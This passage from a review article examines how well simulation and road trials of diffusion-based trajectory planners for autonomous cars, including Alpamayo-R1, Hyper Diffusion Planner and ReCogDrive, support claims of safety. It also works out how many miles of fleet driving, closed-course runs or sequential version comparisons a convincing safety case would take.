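and the car's position moves by the average of its velocities before and after the step. NVIDIA's researchers chose this format because recorded positions contain sensor noise, which often made training less stable. An emergency stop is easy to write in it. From 36 km/h, a value of −8 metres per second squared in the first 12 or 13 places brings the car to a standstill. If the model fails to brake for a pedestrian, the format is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

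The researchers trained the model on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, then fine-tuned it on 700,000 clips with written explanations. They picked clips in which the driver had to make a decision, such as yielding to a pedestrian or bypassing roadworks, and balanced the clips across these situations. For most sudden events, the model has to plan from half a second before the driver reacted. Reactions therefore make up a much larger share of the training data than of ordinary driving, though the examples are still limited to what the human drivers met.

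#### What the flow-matching decoder added

The researchers compared the flow-matching network with one of the same size, trained on the same data, that outputs the trajectory as six word-like tokens. In the AlpaSim simulator, the car drove an average of 1.27 kilometres (spread 0.34) between failures it was responsible for when using the flow-matching network, and 0.59 kilometres (spread 0.17) when using the token network. Acceleration was comfortable in 97 percent of the flow-matching network's plans and 44 percent of the token network's.

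This is a larger closed-loop gain than most comparisons of decoders report. But the two networks also represent motion differently. One uses accelerations and curvatures, and the other picks from a learned set of trajectory codes. The test therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from generating plans from noise and how much comes from the better format. Both distances are also very short compared with real driving, because the researchers chose difficult scenes and the simulator ends a drive at the first failure.

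#### Seventy-five simulated scenes

The main simulation test used 75 difficult 20-second scenes, 25 minutes of driving in total. It compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version that plans without writing an explanation, so it measures the effect of the explanations, not the sampling.

| | Without explanations | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 17.0% ± 3.0 | 11.0% ± 2.0 |
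| Scenes with a close encounter | 4.0% ± 3.0 | 3.0% ± 2.0 |
| Kilometres between failures | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| The same, without rear-end encounters | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The researchers describe the second row as a 25 percent reduction in close encounters. Out of 75 scenes, that is a drop from three to about two, well within the spread. The improvement in staying on the road is more convincing, at about five scenes.

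Other road users repeated their recorded movements in this test, and the researchers excluded any failure that happened after the car had strayed more than 4 metres from its recorded path. This avoids blaming the planner for failures caused by poor images, which get worse away from that path. It also removes some cases in which the car swerves to avoid a hazard and hits something else.

#### The safety reward

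The researchers then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small version of the model with half a billion parameters. They rewarded sound explanations, agreement between the explanation and the trajectory, and safe trajectories. The safety reward included a penalty for any planned collision.

The rate of close encounters started at 6.9 percent. It fell to 5.8 percent with the reward for explanations alone, rose to 6.2 percent when the researchers added the reward for agreement, and fell to 3.7 percent when they added the safety reward. Most of the reduction therefore came from the safety reward, which hardly changed the average distance from the human driver's path.

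These figures come from recorded clips, not AlpaSim. For each clip, the researchers compared the most likely of six generated plans with what the other road users did. The reinforcement learning also works through trajectory tokens that the model uses only in training. On the road, the plan comes from the flow-matching network, which is trained separately using the language model's internal state, so some of the benefit of reinforcement learning may not reach the plan.

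#### On the road

The complete Alpamayo-R1 model takes 99 milliseconds per plan on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card. Writing a 40-token explanation takes 70 milliseconds, and five flow-matching steps take less than 9. A version without explanations needs 29 milliseconds. If a pedestrian steps out one second ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car can stop in time only if all its delays total no more than 0.13 seconds. Planning with the complete model would use about three quarters of that time.

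NVIDIA tested the model in a car in urban traffic. The researchers report that the car handled complex situations without human intervention. In their example, the car slowed for a red light at an intersection, waited, and turned when the light changed.

They give no distance, number of drives or details about a safety driver. They conclude that the improvements in simulation carried over to the road, but they describe only one version on the road, so the drive can't show an improvement over the earlier version. The test shows that the model can control a real car in ordinary traffic, but not how the car would respond to a sudden hazard. The later Alpamayo 1.5 and 2 still hit most of the pedestrians that Theodoridis and colleagues inserted into camera images.

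### Two hundred kilometres in a Chinese city

The longest trial with a stated distance covered 200 kilometres. It tested Hyper Diffusion Planner, which a team from Tsinghua University and Xiaomi's electric-vehicle division describes in *Unleashing the Potential of Diffusion Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Yinan Zheng also led the work on Diffusion Planner. The new system plans from cameras and a laser scanner. It has no preset anchors, and its only rule-based correction is smoothing, so the car follows a trajectory close to the one the diffusion model generated.

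The team used road tests to settle a design question. When the model generated positions, its planned speed jittered. When it generated velocities, the ride was smooth but the path was less accurate. They therefore made the model output velocities and trained it on both:

loss = ‖v̂ − v‖² + ω · ‖positions from v̂ − positions from v‖²

Here v is the recorded velocity, v̂ is the model's estimate, and ω sets the weight of the second term. Adding up the velocities gives the positions. The team proves that this combined loss has the same ideal solution as ordinary diffusion training, whereas some common additions, such as a collision penalty, change that solution. On the real vehicle, the combined loss improved every closed-loop measure.

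Increasing the training data from 100,000 to 20 million frames also spread the samples for the same scene further apart and improved the car's driving. The team did not see this effect on the usual public benchmarks, and thinks the benchmarks' datasets are too small. Small datasets could explain part of the mode collapse that researchers have found in smaller models. However, the team measures variety by the average distance between samples, which also rises if the samples differ only in speed.

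On the road, the vehicle drove a fixed route, and the team recorded how often it succeeded in six common situations:

- starting off
- following a car and stopping behind it
- changing lanes for the route
- yielding to pedestrians and cyclists
- yielding to cross traffic
- turning left or right

The overall score is the average of this success rate and a stability score, which measures how well the car stays centred and keeps to a suitable speed. The success rate gives more weight to more frequent situations. If yielding to pedestrians and cyclists had a weight of 5 percent, a planner that failed to yield in half of those situations would lose only 1.25 of 100 points overall.

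Zheng and colleagues report a tenfold improvement over their base model. If that factor refers to the overall score, which has a fixed maximum, the base model scored at most a tenth of the maximum. The factor would then reflect the weak starting point as much as the finished planner. Even 200 kilometres without a serious crash would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that such crashes happen less often than about once every 67 kilometres.

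### One run finished, one run stalled

The multi-expert planner in *To Route or to Adapt?* is a diffusion planner with small add-on networks, called adapters, for different places. Its road tests took place on a course in Kashiwa, Japan, using a Pixkit 3.0, an electric platform less than 3 metres long with a software speed limit of 40 km/h.

Two kinds of adapter ran on the vehicle. One learned from human judgements of which of two trajectories was better, and the researchers report that it passed validation on the vehicle in April 2026. The other learned from a reward and made two documented autonomous runs on the same day. In the first, the vehicle drove 107 metres and completed the course. In the second, it took over five minutes to creep 72 metres, never exceeding 0.23 metres per second, and then stopped for good. The study's main proposal, an adapter that also trains on scenes from a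 new region, has not yet run on the vehicle.

The researchers scored the recordings with their own checks for safety and comfort.

| Run | Breaches of hard safety limits | Breaches of comfort limits |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 0.1% | 37.7% |
| First autonomous run | 0.8% | 47.7% |
| Second autonomous run | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The stalled run has a perfect record, so the researchers added a separate progress check that flags a vehicle that hardly moves. The human driver broke the comfort limits in more than a third of the recorded moments, whereas the planner's simulated trajectories without any adapter broke them in 0.8 percent of scenes. The researchers attribute the gap to simulated trajectories being smoother than recorded positions, so a planner that looks more comfortable than a human in simulation may not be more comfortable on the road.

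Simulation also showed more collisions with the reward-trained adapter. The researchers inserted another vehicle that cut in or braked hard and checked whether the planned trajectory hit it. Without an adapter, the planner collided in 17 percent of the cut-ins and 48 percent of the braking scenes. With the reward-trained adapter, it collided in 40 and 67 percent, respectively. The test is crude because it treats vehicles as half-metre circles and projects their movement in advance, so only the differences between versions mean much. The Kashiwa data contained no emergency braking, and neither of the two road runs tested it.

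### A blind comparison on a van

The best-designed road trial, reported in *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), is also one of the shortest. It compared the two published versions of ReCogDrive, one trained only by imitation and one fine-tuned with NAVSIM's score as the reward, to test whether the second also drives better on a real road.

The vehicle was a full-size electric van limited to 4 metres per second, about 14 km/h. The two versions drove in pairs, one directly after the other and in random order. Neither the safety driver nor the operator knew which version was driving. Both versions used the same camera, software and controller, and made a new plan every 0.8 seconds. The score was the share of the route that the van completed before the first human intervention, timeout or stall.

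On NAVSIM, the imitation version scored 86.1 and the fine-tuned one 90.4. The main route was 144 metres long with a left curve of about 55 degrees, and neither version finished any of its six drives there. Both planned a path towards the inner kerb, and the safety driver stopped every drive in the first half of the curve. On a straight 60-metre route, both versions completed all three of their drives.

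The fine-tuned version got further into the curve in all six pairs, averaging 51.6 metres against 41.2. If the versions were equally good, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six, so the direction of the difference is fairly well established, but its size is not. A stricter test, which stays valid however often the researchers look at the results, estimated the average gain at between −0.50 and +0.57 of the route.

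Huang and colleagues used both models as published, without training them on data from the van. They adjusted the images to match NAVSIM's camera, but the failures still reflect a mismatch between the vehicle and the training data as much as a weakness in planning. A model that scored 90 out of 100 couldn't take a gentle curve at cycling speed, which shows how little an absolute benchmark score guarantees.

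A ranking on one task may not hold on another. The fine-tuned version handled the curve better, but Theodoridis and colleagues found that the same sequence of training had reduced ReCogDrive's response to a standing pedestrian. That loss doesn't show up in NAVSIM's ordinary traffic, and it could not have shown up on the van's route, which had no staged pedestrians.

### What the trials add up to

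*Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) describes SDD Planner, which the researchers compressed to run on an NVIDIA Orin, a computer made for vehicles. Its 15 denoising steps take 66.5 milliseconds. The researchers used it to drive through two urban situations and judged by inspection that it behaved cautiously around pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming vehicles.

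Li, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning*, put a diffusion planner into Autoware, open-source driving software that runs on real vehicles, but tested it in a simulator. They argue that most benchmarks ignore the delays that arise when a car's programs exchange messages and compete for computing time. They split the planner into three modules so that engineers can inspect the trajectory after each denoising step and change the number of steps without rebuilding the planner.

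| Planner | Distance | Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | not given | city streets | no human intervention |
| Hyper Diffusion Planner | 200 km | fixed urban route | ten times better than its base model |
| Multi-expert planner, reward-trained | 179 m in two runs | test course, small electric vehicle | one run completed, one stalled |
| ReCogDrive, two versions | about 1 km in 20 drives | road, van at up to 14 km/h | main route never completed, straight route always |
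| SDD Planner | two situations | city streets | judged by inspection |

Huang and colleagues surveyed 56 systems in which a robot or driving model learns from its own experience, and described physical evidence as rare. They cited one other driving study, *World Engine*, which compared two versions over about 200 kilometres.

These trials don't show that any car on sale, or any robotaxi carrying passengers, uses a diffusion planner. Xiaomi sells cars, but the paper from its researchers describes a test platform, not a product. The multi-expert study calls the adapter that learned from human judgements a "production" adapter, but the vehicle it names is the same small Pixkit. If a manufacturer confirmed that a production system uses diffusion, that would show that the method is practical, but not that it is safe.

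### What fleet crash records can tell

Driverless taxi services have driven far more miles than any of these trials covered. Waymo's researchers reported in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the company's cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers on comparable roads. The study comes from the company itself, but it was peer reviewed and covers hundreds of thousands of times the distance of the Hyper Diffusion Planner trial.

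These figures are good evidence that a driverless service can reduce serious injuries. They are little evidence about whether sampling trajectories helps, because a crash rate reflects everything the service does. Waymo's cars have laser scanners and radar, follow detailed maps, and operate in areas and conditions that the company has chosen. Any of these could account for a large part of the difference from human drivers. An outsider would need to know which planner the cars used, and see it compared with another planner in the same cars, to credit the planner.

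A single incident is even weaker evidence about the method. The car in the collision near the Santa Monica school had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child. Waymo said that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with such a driver.

But a planner that samples 32 trajectories, a planner that outputs only one and a simple emergency brake could all have produced that stop. The outcome depends mainly on how early the car detected the child and how hard it braked. Only the car's internal records would show whether it evaluated other trajectories, such as steering away, and whether one of those would have avoided the child.

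Public records also list the collisions but seldom the successful stops, so they don't show how often such a stop fails.

### How many miles it takes

Deaths are the most reliable count, because they rarely go unreported, but they are so infrequent that a fleet needs a vast distance to say anything about them. The current US rate is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet with no death in N miles has a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/N, so to show that its rate is no worse than the national one, it needs

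N = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 60,000 miles a year would take about four and a half years to cover 270 million miles, with no major software update during that time.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies. At the national rate, 275 million miles would result in three deaths on average, and even a safer fleet can easily have one.

| Fleet's true death rate | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of none |
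|---|---|---|
| same as the US average | 3 | 5% |
| half | 1.5 | 22% |
| a fifth | 0.6 | 55% |
| a tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

A fleet twice as safe as the average would therefore fail this test nearly four times in five. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, because the upper limit becomes 4.74/N.

The national rate is a rough benchmark for robotaxis because it includes motorways, country roads, old cars and drunk drivers, while robotaxis have mostly worked in cities. A fair comparison needs the rate for human drivers on the same kinds of roads, which Waymo's researchers tried to estimate for injuries.

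### Shorter ways to an answer

Measuring the rate of a more frequent event takes fewer miles. The next table uses the US rate for deaths and invented round numbers for the other events. The third column gives the distance a planner must drive without an event to show that its rate is no worse than the one listed. The last column gives the distance each of two planner versions must drive for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting that one has half the rate of the other.

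| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles without any event | Miles per version to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 4.3 billion |
| Serious-injury crash | 0.1 | 30 million | 470 million |
| Any injury crash | 1 | 3 million | 47 million |
| Emergency braking | 100 | 30,000 | 470,000 |

Counting events more common than deaths shortens the test but gives a less direct answer. Minor crashes are mostly low-speed contacts between cars, so a planner could reduce them without getting better at avoiding pedestrians. Emergency braking is even harder to interpret, because a planner that ignores pedestrians brakes less often than one that stops for them and would therefore look better. Serious injuries are the best compromise because they are more common than deaths but still severe.

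#### Closed courses

On a closed course, testers can send a dummy pedestrian into the car's path hundreds of times, at a chosen distance and speed. If one planner hits the dummy in 20 percent of runs and another in 10 percent, about 200 runs with each are enough to detect the difference. On public roads, a car might drive tens of thousands of miles between such encounters.

Such a test can also measure the speed of each impact, which most simulators ignore. A diffusion planner starts from random noise, so the repeated runs would show how often it samples a plan that stops the car. The blind paired comparisons used by Huang and colleagues would suit this test well, because a safety driver who knows which version is supposed to be better may intervene earlier with the other.

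Closed-course tests cover only the situations that testers thought to stage. They can't measure how often rare hazards occur per mile, and a planner that does well with dummies may do badly with a child who hesitates.

#### Comparing versions within one fleet

The most direct evidence about sampling would come from comparing two versions of a planner that differ only in how they generate or choose trajectories. For example, one might follow a single sample and the other the best of 32. If an operator assigned the versions to cars at random, on the same streets in the same weeks, differences in sensors, maps, weather and traffic would largely cancel out.

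An operator who checks the results every week and stops as soon as one version seems better will often be misled by chance. Huang and colleagues use a test that avoids this. For each drive or scene, they subtract the old version's score from the new one's. After each pair of scores, they recalculate an interval for the average difference, made wide enough to stay valid however often they check it. They accept the new version only if the whole interval is above zero. If the budget runs out first, they keep the old version.

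On 76 pairs of DiffusionDrive-type planners whose true difference on NAVSIM was known, the new test accepted 11 of the 12 real improvements and none of the 59 candidates that were worse. Among simulated versions with no real gain, it also accepted none, while an ordinary test checked after every ten recordings wrongly accepted 5.9 percent, against a nominal rate of 2.5 percent.

Their simulations also show why the comparison has to include unfamiliar places. Versions of DiffusionDrive that kept training on their own selected trajectories gained between 4.7 and 5.8 points on the scenes the developers used to check progress, but lost between 7.5 and 10.7 points in Boston, where they had not trained. Most of that loss also appeared on new recordings from the training cities, so the change of city was not the main problem. An operator who judged a new version by those development scenes would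 probably have released a worse planner.

Most operators still can't drive the number of miles listed for serious injuries in the last column of the table. A fleet comparison could show sooner whether cars whose planners draw more samples stop for more pedestrians, or hit them at lower speeds. Operators could publish those two results without revealing how the planner works.
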